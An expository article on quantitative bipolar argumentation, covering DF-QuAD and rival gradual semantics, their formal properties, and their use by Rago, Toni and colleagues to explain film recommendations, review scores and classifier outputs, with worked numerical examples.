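# Quantitative bipolar argumentation as a way of explaining recommenders and classifiers: the work of Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues

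## How arguments for and against receive a numerical strength

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasons for and against a claim and uses them to evaluate it. It represents arguments as nodes in a graph, with arrows showing which argument counts for or against which. Since the late 2010s, researchers around Francesca Toni at Imperial College London have used such graphs to explain the outputs of other AI systems, such as why a recommender system suggested a particular film or why a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) put a case in a particular category. An argument in these graphs can be a sentence, a film, an actor, a single input feature or anything else that can count for or against something. Most of the graphs include numbers, and the standard form is the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF).

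The papers behind the numerical side of the work date from 2016 and 2018. Antonio Rago's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Gradual evaluation in argumentation frameworks*, combined the two halves of the programme, the calculation of strengths and the explanation of recommendations. His supervisors were Francesca Toni and the engineer Marco Aurisicchio. Toni is Professor in Computational Logic at Imperial College London, where she leads the Computational Logic and Argumentation group (CLArg). By 2026 Rago was at King's College London, with an honorary lectureship at Imperial. Pietro Baroni, of the University of Brescia, co-wrote much of the theory.

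### From attack graphs to QBAFs

The starting point is a 1995 paper in which Phan Minh Dung ignored the content of arguments and considered only the attacks between them. If b attacks a, and c attacks b, then c is accepted because nothing attacks it, b is rejected because c attacks it, and a is accepted because its only attacker has been rejected. This assessment is qualitative, since each argument is either acceptable or not.

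Later authors added support as a second relation, which gives a bipolar argumentation framework. Support differs from the help that *a* gets from *c* in the example, where *c* only attacks an attacker of *a*. In the 2024 overview *A Little of That Human Touch*, Rago cites user studies that confirmed this distinction and found that support matches how people reason. The last addition is a base score, the strength of an argument before its attackers and supporters are considered.

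Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, define a QBAF as a quadruple ⟨X, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩. X is a set of arguments. R⁻ is the set of attacks and R⁺ the set of supports, each of which is an ordered pair of arguments. The function τ gives every argument a base score on an ordered scale, usually the numbers from 0 to 1. A QBAF with no supports and every base score at the maximum reduces to one of Dung's graphs.

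A gradual semantics is a rule σ that uses all this to compute a final strength for each argument. In the common ones, an aggregation function first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into a single number, and an influence function then uses that number to raise or lower the argument's base score.

### DF-QuAD

DF-QuAD, the semantics that the Imperial group uses most, came out of engineering design, where teams record a question, the possible answers, and the points for and against each answer. An earlier algorithm, QuAD, also scored the answers, but its scores could change abruptly. It computed one value from an argument's attackers and another from its supporters, and averaged the two only if the argument had both. For example, an argument with base score 0.5 and one attacker of strength 1 has strength 0, but adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises its strength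 to about 0.25. In 2016 Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed DF-QuAD in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* to avoid such jumps. It gives 0.005 in the same example. They thought that either algorithm could suit some applications.

DF-QuAD treats the two sides separately at first. If the arguments on one side have strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

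1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

and an empty side counts as 0. Readers who know some probability will recognise the chance that at least one of n independent events happens. Each further argument closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so the total never exceeds 1. Write vₐ for the combined attackers, vₛ for the combined supporters and v₀ for the base score. The final strength is then

- v₀ − v₀ · (vₐ − vₛ) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters;
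- v₀ + (1 − v₀) · (vₛ − vₐ) if the supporters are stronger.

The argument's strength moves from its base score towards 0 or 1, and the difference between the two sides is the fraction of that distance it covers.

Suppose an argument has a base score of 0.5, two supporters with strengths 0.6 and 0.5, and one attacker with strength 0.4. The supporters' combined strength is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. This is 0.4 more than the attacker's strength, so the argument's score moves four tenths of the way from 0.5 to 1, giving a final strength of 0.7.

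In a larger graph, the calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works inwards. In one case that Rago and colleagues took from design practice, the question is whether a building management system or the users should control the ventilation in a room. Two points support the management system: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three further points attack the second of these (the user controls are fairly simple, elderly people in difficulty probably have carers, and the building is for young professionals). If every base score is 0.5, the three attackers have a combined strength of 0.875, which reduces the strength of the point about elderly occupants to 0.0625. That point then adds very little to the support from the energy argument, and the management system ends at about 0.77. User control has one supporter and one attacker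 of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5.

This works in a single pass as long as the graph has no cycles. When arguments attack or support each other in a circle, their strengths are the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni sketched a proof that a solution exists for a version of DF-QuAD with every base score fixed at 0.5, and conjectured that it is unique. More generally, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* that repeated updating may not converge on some cyclic graphs, which leaves the strengths undefined. Making the updates continuous fixes the known cases.

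### A rival rule and a different winner

Nico Potyka, who co-wrote that paper, had proposed another semantics, quadratic energy, in 2018. It adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers to get α, then computes E = α² / (1 + α²), which always lies between 0 and 1. The argument's strength is its base score moved a fraction E of the way to 1 if α is positive, or to 0 if α is negative.

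On the small graph above, α = 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7 and E is about 0.33, so the final strength is about 0.66, compared with 0.7 under DF-QuAD. The two semantics can also rank options differently. In another example, two options each have a base score of 0.5 and no attackers. The first has one supporter of strength 0.9, and the second has two of strength 0.6. DF-QuAD gives 0.95 to the first and 0.92 to the second, while quadratic energy gives 0.72 and 0.80. A system that recommends the stronger option would therefore choose the first under DF-QuAD and the second under quadratic energy. An explanation that reports strengths thus depends on the semantics as well as on the graph.

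### Balance and monotonicity

Because so many rules were possible, researchers began to list properties that a reasonable rule should have. As the lists grew, the same idea often appeared under different names. One property, for graphs with attacks only, is that an argument without attackers keeps its base score. Another, for graphs with supports only, is that an argument without supporters keeps its base score. Baroni and colleagues collected 29 such properties, traced them to 11 more general ones, and then derived those from two principles.

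Both principles rely on comparing sets of arguments. One set is at least as strong as another if each argument in the second can be paired with a different argument in the first that is at least as strong. The first set is stronger if this does not also hold in reverse.

Balance relates a single argument's strength to its base score. The two are equal if the argument's attackers and supporters are equally strong as sets. The strength is lower than the base score if the attackers are the stronger set, and higher if the supporters are. *Strict* balance adds the converse, so if the strength is lower than the base score, the attackers are the stronger set, and if it is higher, the supporters are.

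Monotonicity requires one argument to be at least as strong as another if its base score is at least as high, its set of supporters is at least as strong and its set of attackers is no stronger. Strict monotonicity also requires the first argument to be stronger if it has an advantage in any of these.

Baroni and colleagues leave the comparison behind "below", "above" and "higher" as a parameter. It can mean strictly less (<), less than or equal (≤), or strictly less except that ties are allowed at some chosen value, such as the bottom of the scale. The exception allows for arguments whose strength is already 0, which cannot get weaker however many attackers are added. A fully strict comparison would therefore rule out any semantics that reaches the ends of its scale.

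Balance and monotonicity imply all 11 general properties from the literature only in their strict versions. Plain balance implies only the first three: an argument with no attackers or supporters has a strength equal to its base score, one with only attackers has a lower strength, and one with only supporters has a higher strength. Strict balance adds two more, that an argument whose strength is below its base score has at least one attacker, and that one whose strength is above it has at least one supporter. Plain monotonicity implies only that arguments in equal circumstances have equal strength. The other five properties, which cover what happens when attackers, supporters or base scores change, require strict monotonicity.

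The implication holds in one direction only, and strict balance is demanding. Take an argument with base score 0.5, two supporters of strength 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.6. DF-QuAD raises its strength to 0.575 and quadratic energy to about 0.57. Under strict balance, however, the supporters do not count as the stronger set, because neither is strong enough to be paired with the attacker. Both semantics therefore violate strict balance, though they satisfy the two properties it was meant to guarantee. Any rule that lets several weak arguments outweigh a strong one will violate strict balance in the same way. Baroni and colleagues check ten semantics, not including DF-QuAD, against the principles and report the same failure for two older ones. The same three researchers followed the paper with a longer journal article in 2019.

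The principles matter for explanation because one can use them to identify attacks and supports. One starts from the numbers inside an AI system and checks which influences behave as attacks or supports should, rather than starting from attacks and supports and computing strengths. The work on recommenders does this with variants of the principles called weak balance and fluid monotonicity, and the work on classifiers does it with a related property called bi-variate reinforcement.

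### When one strong argument hides the rest

Under DF-QuAD, adding an attacker can leave an argument's strength unchanged, so whether DF-QuAD meets the condition that attackers weaken an argument can depend on whether the condition uses < or ≤. For example, an argument with a base score of 0.5, one attacker of strength 1 and one supporter of strength 1 has a strength of 0.5, because the two sides cancel. Adding a second attacker of strength 1 doesn't change the result, because the attackers' combined strength is already at its maximum of 1. Under quadratic energy, the second attacker lowers α from 0 to −1, E becomes 0.5, and the strength falls to 0.25.

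Under the pairing test, the two attackers are a stronger set than the single supporter, so balance with < requires a strength below 0.5. DF-QuAD gives exactly 0.5, so it fails with < and passes with ≤. The result is the same for strict monotonicity. An exception for ties at 0 or 1 does not help, because this tie is at 0.5. The attacking side has reached its limit, but the argument's own strength could still fall.

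Rago and colleagues themselves state as a proposition that one attacker or supporter of maximum strength saturates its side. The properties that the 2016 paper proved for DF-QuAD, as the 2018 analysis restates them, also guarantee only that a further attacker never raises the strength and a further supporter never lowers it. So someone using DF-QuAD to explain a result can safely say that an attacker did not help, but cannot always say that it made a difference.

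Alfano, Greco and colleagues at the University of Calabria made saturation one of their main objections in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (May 2026). They also fault DF-QuAD because a single unopposed attacker of strength 1 takes any argument to 0, whatever its base score. In their table of properties, they mark DF-QuAD as failing monotonicity too. This seems too harsh, because their wording requires only a strength that is equal or greater, and DF-QuAD meets that.

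Quadratic energy does not satisfy them either, because it uses only the difference between the two sums. Suppose every argument has base score 1, and the attackers and supporters have no attackers or supporters of their own. Two attackers and no supporters lower the target's strength to 0.2, and so do 102 attackers and 100 supporters, although the second dispute is nearly even. They therefore scale the difference α by the size of the dispute, multiplying it by its absolute value and dividing by either the total of the two sums or the larger of them. One new semantics replaces α with this quantity in the quadratic energy formula. The other, at its default setting, adds half of this quantity to the base score and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

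The table shows what all four rules give for the two graphs already described, with a base score of 0.5 throughout. Where two numbers appear, the first comes from dividing by the total and the second from dividing by the larger sum.

| Semantics | Supporters 0.6 and 0.5, attacker 0.4 | One attacker and one supporter of strength 1 | The same with a second attacker of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
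| DF-QuAD | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Modified quadratic energy | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.40 |
| Double rectified linear unit | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.25 |

Under both new rules, the second attacker changes the argument's strength. But the cut-off in the last rule brings back a version of the other complaint, because two unopposed attackers of strength 1 reduce any argument's strength to 0, whatever its base score, whereas one is enough in DF-QuAD.

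Whether saturation is a defect depends on what a strength of 1 means, which the formal principles cannot determine. If it means that a reason is conclusive, a second conclusive reason on the same side adds nothing, and DF-QuAD correctly leaves the strength unchanged. But a second vote should count if a strength of 1 means one voter's full approval. Prakken (2021) argues more generally that anyone who proposes or evaluates a gradual account should say which aspect of argument strength it models and how to interpret the arguments and relations.

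### Where the base scores come from

The base scores, taken as given so far, can come from social media votes, or a designer can set them all to 0.5 when there is no better option. When the graph represents another AI system, they can come from that system's data. If the graph is meant to help a person decide, that person is the natural source, but few people can say whether an argument deserves 0.6 or 0.7.

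In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) ask users only to rank arguments. A user may prefer one argument to another, prefer it much more, or be indifferent. A function then converts the ranking into base scores. It must give preferred arguments higher scores and equally ranked ones the same score, and a "much more" preference must produce a wider gap than a plain one.

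Their running example is a robot that feeds a patient and has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. The arguments include boredom, stress, the risk of choking and a niece's visit. When every base score is 0.5, quadratic energy gives 0.5 to slow and 0.505 to fast, so the robot chooses the fast pace. If a user ranks safety first, relaxation second and enjoyment last, the base scores might instead range from 0.75 down to 0.25. Slow then scores 0.54 and fast 0.45, so changing only the base scores reverses the decision.

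A ranking only partly determines the scores, however. Scores between 0.85 and 0.9 can follow the same ranking as scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and Civit and colleagues warn that the narrower range may not separate the arguments enough to be useful. Someone has to choose the limits and how many times wider a "much more preferred" gap should be than a "more preferred" one. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9 and a ratio of three, if the first argument is much preferred to the second and the second is preferred to the third, their scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

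Using 0 and 1 as the limits can lead to saturation, as Civit and colleagues also point out. Lowering the upper limit to 0.9 reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the hard case above, replacing each strength of 1 with 0.9 lets the second attacker change the result under DF-QuAD, but only from 0.5 to 0.455. Under quadratic energy, the result falls to about 0.28.

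## Explaining recommendations and review scores as arguments

Rago, Cocarascu and Toni's film recommender works from users' ratings and has no base scores, so it avoids the problem of choosing them. They introduced it in *Argumentation-Based Recommendations* (2018), and Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues rebuilt it in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations* (2020).

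Both versions start from an aspect-item framework, a graph that links items such as films to aspects such as actors, directors and genres. Each aspect has one type, such as actor for Audrey Hepburn or genre for drama. Users can rate items and aspects from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. Most possible ratings are missing, and the system predicts them.

The 2020 version starts with the aspects. If the user has rated an aspect, that rating stands. If not, the system calculates two averages over the films that have the aspect. One, m, covers the films this user has rated. The other, s, covers the remaining films and uses the ratings of similar users, weighted by how similar they are. The predicted rating of the aspect is

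(m + φ · s) / (1 + φ),

where φ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how much other people's tastes count. With no ratings from similar users the prediction is m, with none from the user it is φ · s, and with neither it is 0.

The system then predicts a rating for each film the user has not rated. It averages the scores of the film's aspects within each type, giving one number for its actors and another for its genres. The prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by how much each type matters to the user.

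In the 2020 paper's example, a user rates *My Fair Lady* 1, *The Birds* 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* −0.8. Hepburn appears only in *My Fair Lady*, so her predicted rating is 1. All three films count as dramas, so drama's predicted rating is (1 + 0.4 − 0.8) / 3 = 0.2. Only *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* counts as a romance, so romance gets −0.8. *Breakfast at Tiffany's* has Hepburn and both genres, so its actor average is 1 and its genre average is (0.2 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.3. With a weight of 0.5 for actors and 0.8 for genres, its predicted rating is (0.5 − 0.24) / 1.3 = 0.2, a mildly positive score.

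### From ratings to attacks and supports

To turn this calculation into a graph of arguments, Rago and colleagues draw an arrow wherever one rating helps to determine another. Arrows run from films to aspects the user has not rated, and from aspects to films the user has not rated. An arrow is a support if the rating at its start is positive and an attack if that rating is negative. *My Fair Lady* therefore supports Hepburn and drama, while *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* attacks drama and romance. Hepburn and drama support *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, and romance attacks it. The predicted ratings serve as the arguments' strengths. Because the arguments have no base scores, the result is a bipolar argumentation framework, not a QBAF.

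The 2018 version also had a third relation, which made it a tripolar framework. Suppose a film's only actor has a rating of 1, and a second film has the same actor and three others about whom the user is neutral. The actor average is 1 for the first film and 0.25 for the second, so the neutral actors lower the average. They can't be attackers, though, because a film with only neutral actors should get 0, not a negative rating. Rago and colleagues therefore said that such aspects *neutralise* a film, meaning they pull its rating towards the midpoint.

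In 2020 they dropped this relation because the feedback they wanted from users involved only attackers and supporters. Neutral aspects still dilute the average, but the graph no longer shows this.

### Weak balance and fluid monotonicity

The 2018 paper links the labels to the numbers through a property called weak balance. If an argument is affected by exactly one other argument, its strength must be negative when the other argument attacks it, positive when the other supports it, and 0 when the other neutralises it. Weak balance is much weaker than the balance principle for QBAFs, since it covers only arguments with a single influence.

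The definitions of the 2018 system allow exceptions to weak balance, although Rago and colleagues state as a proposition that the system satisfies it. In that version, similar users' ratings of a film also directly affected its predicted rating, but the graph did not show this effect. For example, a film might have one genre, no other aspects and an average rating of 0.5 from similar users. If the user has rated the genre −0.1 and both weights are 1, the film's predicted rating is (0.5 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. The graph then shows a film with one attacker, no supporters and a positive rating. In the 2020 version, similar users' ratings affect a film's predicted rating only through its aspects, and weak balance holds.

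The redesign was also meant to satisfy a new property, fluid monotonicity. When an argument's strength rises or falls, the strength of any argument it attacks or supports must move in the same direction. This is expected for supporters, but for attackers it reverses ordinary monotonicity, under which a stronger attacker makes its target weaker.

The reversal comes from the signed scale. In DF-QuAD, an attacker's strength lies between 0 and 1 and measures only the force of the attack, while the arrow shows that it is an attack. In the recommender, the sign of a rating determines whether it counts as an attack or a support, and its size determines the force. Romance attacks *Breakfast at Tiffany's* because its rating is −0.8. Raising that rating to −0.4 weakens the attack, and the film's rating rises from 0.2 to 0.32. At 0.4, romance supports the film, whose rating is then 0.57. Rago and colleagues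 call the property fluid because the argument's meaning changes from "the user dislikes this" to "the user likes this" as its rating rises.

### Three explanations and the replies they allow

The 2020 system can present the same graph in three formats, each of which lets a user object to a recommendation or to the lack of one.

The tabular explanation lists up to three aspects with their types and star ratings. These are the strongest supporters of a film that the system recommends, or the strongest attackers of one it advises against. For *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, which it recommends, they are Audrey Hepburn with five stars out of five and drama with three. The user replies by correcting the star ratings.

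The textual explanation covers fewer aspects but includes earlier steps in the reasoning. It names one type, then the most prominent aspect of that type, then the film that led to the aspect's rating. In the example, the user reads that the system expects them to like the film because of its actors, and that it inferred they like Hepburn from their rating of *My Fair Lady*. The user can reply that actors don't matter to them, that they dislike Hepburn, or that they dislike *My Fair Lady*. If the system had inferred that they like Hepburn from similar users' ratings, they could also reply that they don't care what other people think.

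The conversational explanation has the same content and replies as the textual one, but the user sees each step only after asking for it. Users differed in which format they preferred.

Each reply changes a number in the model. Rejecting an aspect or a film gives it a rating of the opposite sign, and dismissing a type or other people's opinions reduces the corresponding constant. The paper does not specify the size of the change. The table shows how the replies would affect *Breakfast at Tiffany's* for one choice of new values.

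| The user's reply | Change in the model | New predicted rating (was 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| I dislike Audrey Hepburn | Hepburn: 1 → −1 | −0.57 |
| I dislike *My Fair Lady* | *My Fair Lady*: 1 → −1 | −0.77 |
| I don't care about actors | Actor weight: 0.5 → 0.1 | −0.16 |

The second reply has the largest effect because *My Fair Lady* also counts towards drama, whose rating falls from 0.2 to −0.47.

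Rago and colleagues say that the textual and conversational formats name the type with the biggest effect on the prediction, but their formula picks the type with the highest average and ignores the weights. In their tests on Netflix data, they gave genres a weight of 0.8 and actors a weight of 0.1. If a film's actors averaged 0.9 and its genres averaged 0.6, the genres would contribute far more to the prediction (0.48 against 0.09 before the final division), yet the user would read that the actors were the reason. The 2018 version had included the weights in this choice.

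### Which way the ratings move, and whether they improve

Rago and colleagues set out to prove the direction of the replies' effects. Correcting the rating of an aspect moves the predicted rating of every unrated film with that aspect in the same direction. This follows from the averaging, and it means a complaint about one film also changes the predictions for others like it.

They claim the same for films: if a user rejects a film, the predicted rating of every unrated aspect that the film supported should fall. Their proof sketch omits the case where the user is rating the film for the first time. The film then moves from the similar users' average into the user's own, where it counts for more. Suppose an actor has made two films. The user gave the first −1, and similar users' ratings of the second average 0.5. With φ at 0.1, the value used in the MovieLens tests, the actor's predicted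 rating is (−1 + 0.05) / 1.1 = −0.86. If the user now gives the second film −0.2, the actor's predicted rating rises to (−1 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.6. This is a reasonable estimate, since the user dislikes the second film much less than the first, but it violates both the guarantee and fluid monotonicity. The guarantee does hold when the user changes an existing rating.

For the other two replies, the proofs concern contributions, not predicted ratings. When someone says that actors don't matter, actors have less effect on every prediction. This lowers the predicted ratings of some films with actors they like and can raise those of films with actors they dislike.

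None of this shows that the recommendations get better, which would require the predictions to move closer to what the user actually thinks of films they have not yet rated. The 2020 abstract nevertheless says that feedback mechanisms "guarantee that recommendations will improve with time". The body of the paper only posits that predictions will come to match a user's preferences as the user interacts more, and leaves an experimental test to future work because it would need a large user study. In the later journal article *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (2021), Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues again describe the system's ability to improve itself as "proven theoretically".

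The 2018 paper gives a reason to doubt that improvement is automatic. If a user says that directors are unimportant and the system reduces their weight, the predicted ratings of films that the user would have loved may fall too. Rago and colleagues suggested that the system should then recalibrate the other aspects, but they did not say how.

Another objection is that the formal properties are true by construction, and that the vocabulary of argument only adds labels to a sum. A weighted average with positive weights rises whenever one of its inputs rises, and the system calls an input an attack exactly when it is negative. I think this objection is mostly right, but checking the properties can still reveal inputs missing from the graph. The 2018 system was also built from averages, and it failed weak balance because its graph left out one of its inputs. Because the properties depend on how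 this system computes its predictions, the proofs don't carry over to a recommender that computes them differently.

### Accuracy

Because the recommender was designed to have these explanations, it matters how much the design reduces its accuracy. Rago and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within one star of the user's rating on a five-star scale. This is generous, because a program that predicted four stars for everything would be correct for every rating of three, four or five. Neither paper includes such a program among its baselines. The baselines are six standard algorithms, such as nearest neighbours and singular value decomposition (SVD).

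| Test | 2018 system | 2020 system | Six baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2018 set-up | 93–95% | – | 83–88% |
| Netflix, 2020 set-up | 77% | 86% | 84–88% |
| MovieLens 100K | – | 84% | 82–87% |
| MovieLens development set | – | 77% | 79–82% |

Both Netflix tests used ratings of the same 528 films. In 2018 the researchers tested the system on people who had rated few films, with five to ten of each person's ratings in the training data. In 2020 they held back 30 ratings from each person who had rated more than 30 films, and ten from each person who had rated between 10 and 30. They also measured similarity between users by their film ratings instead of their genre preferences. The 2018 system was well ahead of every baseline in the first test and well behind all of them in the second, while the baselines' results barely changed. Its lead in the first paper therefore depended on how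 the test was set up, and Rago and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of ratings in the new test.

The 2020 system does better. On the Netflix data, only SVD beats it, and on MovieLens 100K it ranks in the middle. On the MovieLens development set, which has many more films and fewer users, it ranks last. The paper's description, "competitive", is fair for the first two datasets but too generous for the third.

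In both versions the researchers set the weights by hand and used the same weights for every user. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *When factorization meets argumentation*, learn them from data. Their model represents users and features (their word for aspects) as vectors, and calculates a user's rating of a feature as the inner product of their vectors. It also accounts for context, such as the user's location. As in the 2018 system, features support, attack or neutralise a recommendation according to the sign of their ratings. The model satisfies weak balance.

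Zhong and Negre report that their model beats both earlier systems, although their results include only one entry for the aspect-item approach, with preset constants. On Yelp reviews of bars and restaurants, that entry has a root-mean-square error of 1.40, against 1.10 for their model and 1.18 for plain matrix factorisation, the standard method of this kind. The gap is wider on records of app use, at 1.17 against 0.52. A version of their model with no context and the same type weights for everyone already reaches 1.16 on Yelp, so most of the gain there comes from learning how users rate features. The model's explanations are shorter, however. A user can learn that the model predicts they will like a feature, but the prediction comes from a pair of learned vectors, so they cannot trace it further back, as they could trace Hepburn's rating to *My Fair Lady*.

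### Explaining what reviewers thought

A recommender predicts one person's opinion, whereas a review site condenses many opinions into one score. Toni's group does use QBAFs to explain review scores. *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents* (Cocarascu, Rago and Toni, 2019) addresses the Tomatometer, the percentage of critics on Rotten Tomatoes who gave a film a positive review. This percentage doesn't show what the critics liked or disliked. The paper's argumentative dialogical agent, ADA, extracts arguments from review snippets, builds a QBAF for the film and uses a gradual semantics to compute the film's strength. Users can then ask ADA why the film scored as it did.

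The arguments in this QBAF are the film, its features (such as the acting) and narrower features (such as one actor's performance). Whether a narrower feature supports or attacks the broader one above it depends on what the critics thought of both. If they liked the acting overall, praise for one actor supports the argument about the acting. If they disliked the acting, that argument counts against the film, and praise for one actor attacks the argument.

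Suppose the argument that critics disliked the acting has a base score of 0.4 and attacks a film with a base score of 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, the film's strength falls to 0.36. If praise for one actor, with a strength of 0.5, attacks the argument about the acting, that argument's strength drops to 0.2 and the film's recovers to 0.48. The praise helps the film, as it should, through two attacks. The recommender dealt with the same problem by putting the sign in the rating. ADA keeps strengths between 0 and 1 and puts the sign in the arrows, so ordinary monotonicity applies.

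Cocarascu and colleagues found the resulting strengths "comparable with" the Tomatometer, which is some evidence that ADA has not misread the reviews. But they also call the Tomatometer "arguably over-simplified", and agreement with it cannot show that ADA's strengths are a better measure. Where the two differ, the comparison does not indicate which is closer to what the critics meant.

To use ADA on other products, someone has to work out which features a product has and which are parts of others, since this determines where the arrows go. *ADA-X* (2025) presents an online system that automates this step. It uses either the older language model BERT or a large language model to extract a hierarchy of features from customer reviews, and ADA then adds the attacks and supports. Its developers tested it on reviews of Amazon products and Disneyland. They had a language model judge the hierarchies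 and compared the aggregated scores with the customers' original ratings. This comparison again measures agreement with the kind of score that the system is supposed to improve on.

Zhang, Conia and Rago (2025), in *Meronymic Ontology Extraction via Large Language Models*, studied the extraction step more closely. Their method finds the features that reviewers mention, merges synonyms such as "strap" and "wristband", discards irrelevant terms and identifies which features are parts of others. They ran it on five kinds of product, including watches and stand mixers, and compared it with an earlier method based on BERT. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated the extracted part-whole relations from 1 to 5. With hierarchies of equal size, the new method scored between 3.40 and 4.56, and the BERT method between 2.47 and 3.43. The new method took about 39 minutes per product, while the BERT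 method took under seven.

Some of the model's advantage in the relation scores may come from agreeing with Gemini about what counts as a part. Zhang and colleagues trained it to recognise part-whole relations on 1,000 examples that Gemini produced, and a model from the same family did the scoring. They left a check against human judgement to future work.

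## Explaining classifiers through attack and support

In the film recommender, the sign of a rating showed whether it counted as an attack or a support. Most classifiers have no such sign. For example, a neural network that assesses loan applications turns income, debts and age into a probability, but nothing inside it marks an influence as for or against approval.

*Forging Argumentative Explanations from Causal Models* (Rago, Russo and colleagues, 2021) proposes using formal properties to identify the attacks and supports, which reverses the properties' usual role. The classifier's values serve as the arguments' strengths, and an influence counts as an attack or a support only if it behaves as the relevant property requires.

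### From a property to an explanation mould

They chose bi-variate reinforcement, a property that Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim introduced in 2018. It requires that strengthening an attacker never strengthens its target and that strengthening a supporter never weakens its target.

Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, turn this into a test for causal models. In a causal model, some variables get their values from outside and equations compute the rest. An influence runs from X to Y if the equation for Y uses X. For a given input, the influence is an attack if

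- raising X never raises Y,
- lowering X never lowers Y, and
- at least one change in X does change Y.

An influence of X on Y is a support if raising X never lowers Y, lowering X never raises Y, and at least one change to X changes Y. The explanation omits any influence that is neither an attack nor a support. Rago and colleagues call such a set of conditions an explanation mould. Like the 2020 recommender's graph, the resulting explanation is a bipolar argumentation framework, not a QBAF.

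Their example is a group of people deciding whether to enter a pizzeria. They enter if they think it is properly Italian, and they think so if the menu spells "margherita" correctly and there is no pineapple on the pizzas. Suppose both conditions hold, so they enter. A misspelling would make them stop thinking the place is Italian, so the correct spelling supports "Italian". Adding pineapple would do the same, so pineapple attacks "Italian". "Italian" in turn supports entering.

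Pineapple is an attacker here even though the menu has none, because the arrow describes the effect of adding pineapple rather than the effect of the present amount. The arrows also depend on the input, as the table shows for all four cases.

| "Margherita" correct | Pineapple | Seems Italian | Influence of spelling | Influence of pineapple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | support | attack |
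| yes | yes | no | none | attack |
| no | no | no | support | none |
| no | yes | no | none | none |

In the last row, both faults are present and correcting only one would not help, so the explanation gives no reason why the place doesn't seem Italian. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the mould does not cover cases where several variables have to change together.

They prove that each input has exactly one explanation for a given choice of variables, that no influence is both an attack and a support, and that every arrow corresponds to an influence in the model. They also prove that if all variables are binary, changing an attacker or supporter always changes its target. Four of the eight proofs take only a line or two, because those results follow almost directly from the definitions.

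### Disagreement with SHAP

The usual way to explain a classifier is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, which is based on an idea from game theory, averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of the other features.

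In *Explaining classifiers' outputs with causal models and argumentation* (2023), Rago, Russo and colleagues compared their mould with SHAP. They trained a small neural network and a naive Bayes classifier on each of two datasets, FICO (10,458 credit records with 23 features) and COMPAS (6,950 records of criminal defendants with 12 features). Each of the four models was right about 71% of the time.

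Although the models were about equally accurate, their explanations differed greatly. On FICO, the mould classed 87.3% of the neural network's influences as attacks or supports, but only 28.3% of the Bayes classifier's. On COMPAS, the figures were 77.3% and 64.2%. The mould and SHAP agreed on less than 40% of influences for FICO and less than 20% for COMPAS. For the FICO neural network, they gave opposite signs about half the time.

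The signs of the two methods mean different things, so this does not show that either method is wrong. A positive SHAP value means that the feature's present value favours the present output, whereas a support means that a higher value would raise the output. In the pizzeria, the absence of pineapple favours entering, so an attribution method should give it a positive number, but pineapple is an attacker in the mould. A user who read that attack as a negative attribution would wrongly conclude that the absence of pineapple counted against entering.

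The mould also requires an order on each feature's values. Half the COMPAS features have no natural order, so Rago and colleagues gave them a random one. For a feature with two unordered values, swapping the order turns every attack into a support, so the label is uninformative about the classifier unless the reader knows which value counts as higher.

The mould is better suited to telling people what to change. To rank features, Rago and colleagues consider only the values in the recommended direction that would flip the classification. For each of these values, they divide the change in probability by the number of steps from the present value, and the sum is the feature's importance. Suppose an applicant has a 0.4 probability of approval and needs 0.5. If raising their income by one, two or three steps would give 0.45, 0.6 or 0.7, the first step contributes nothing because it falls short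 of 0.5, and the importance of income is 0 + 0.2/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.2. They report that this ranking beats SHAP's on a common metric for counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what would have produced a different result.

### When the deciding feature disappears

The mould can also miss an influence when only one feature matters. Suppose a health check uses only blood pressure, which can be low, medium or high, and gives the positive class only for medium. For a patient with medium blood pressure, raising the value lowers the output, so the influence can't be a support, and lowering the value also lowers the output, so it can't be an attack. The explanation therefore leaves out blood pressure, even though it is the only feature that affects the result.

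Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, call an explanation correct if every effect it shows is real, and complete if it shows every real effect. Reinforcement guarantees only correctness, and even a graph with no arrows satisfies it.

One of their examples is exclusive or (XOR), a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. They consider a graph with an arrow only where a feature pushes the output the same way whatever the other features are. For XOR, this graph has no arrows. The 2022 mould avoids this failure by looking at one input at a time. When both features are 0, raising either one raises the output, so both are supports. But looking at one input at a time does not help with the blood pressure example or the last row of the pizzeria table.

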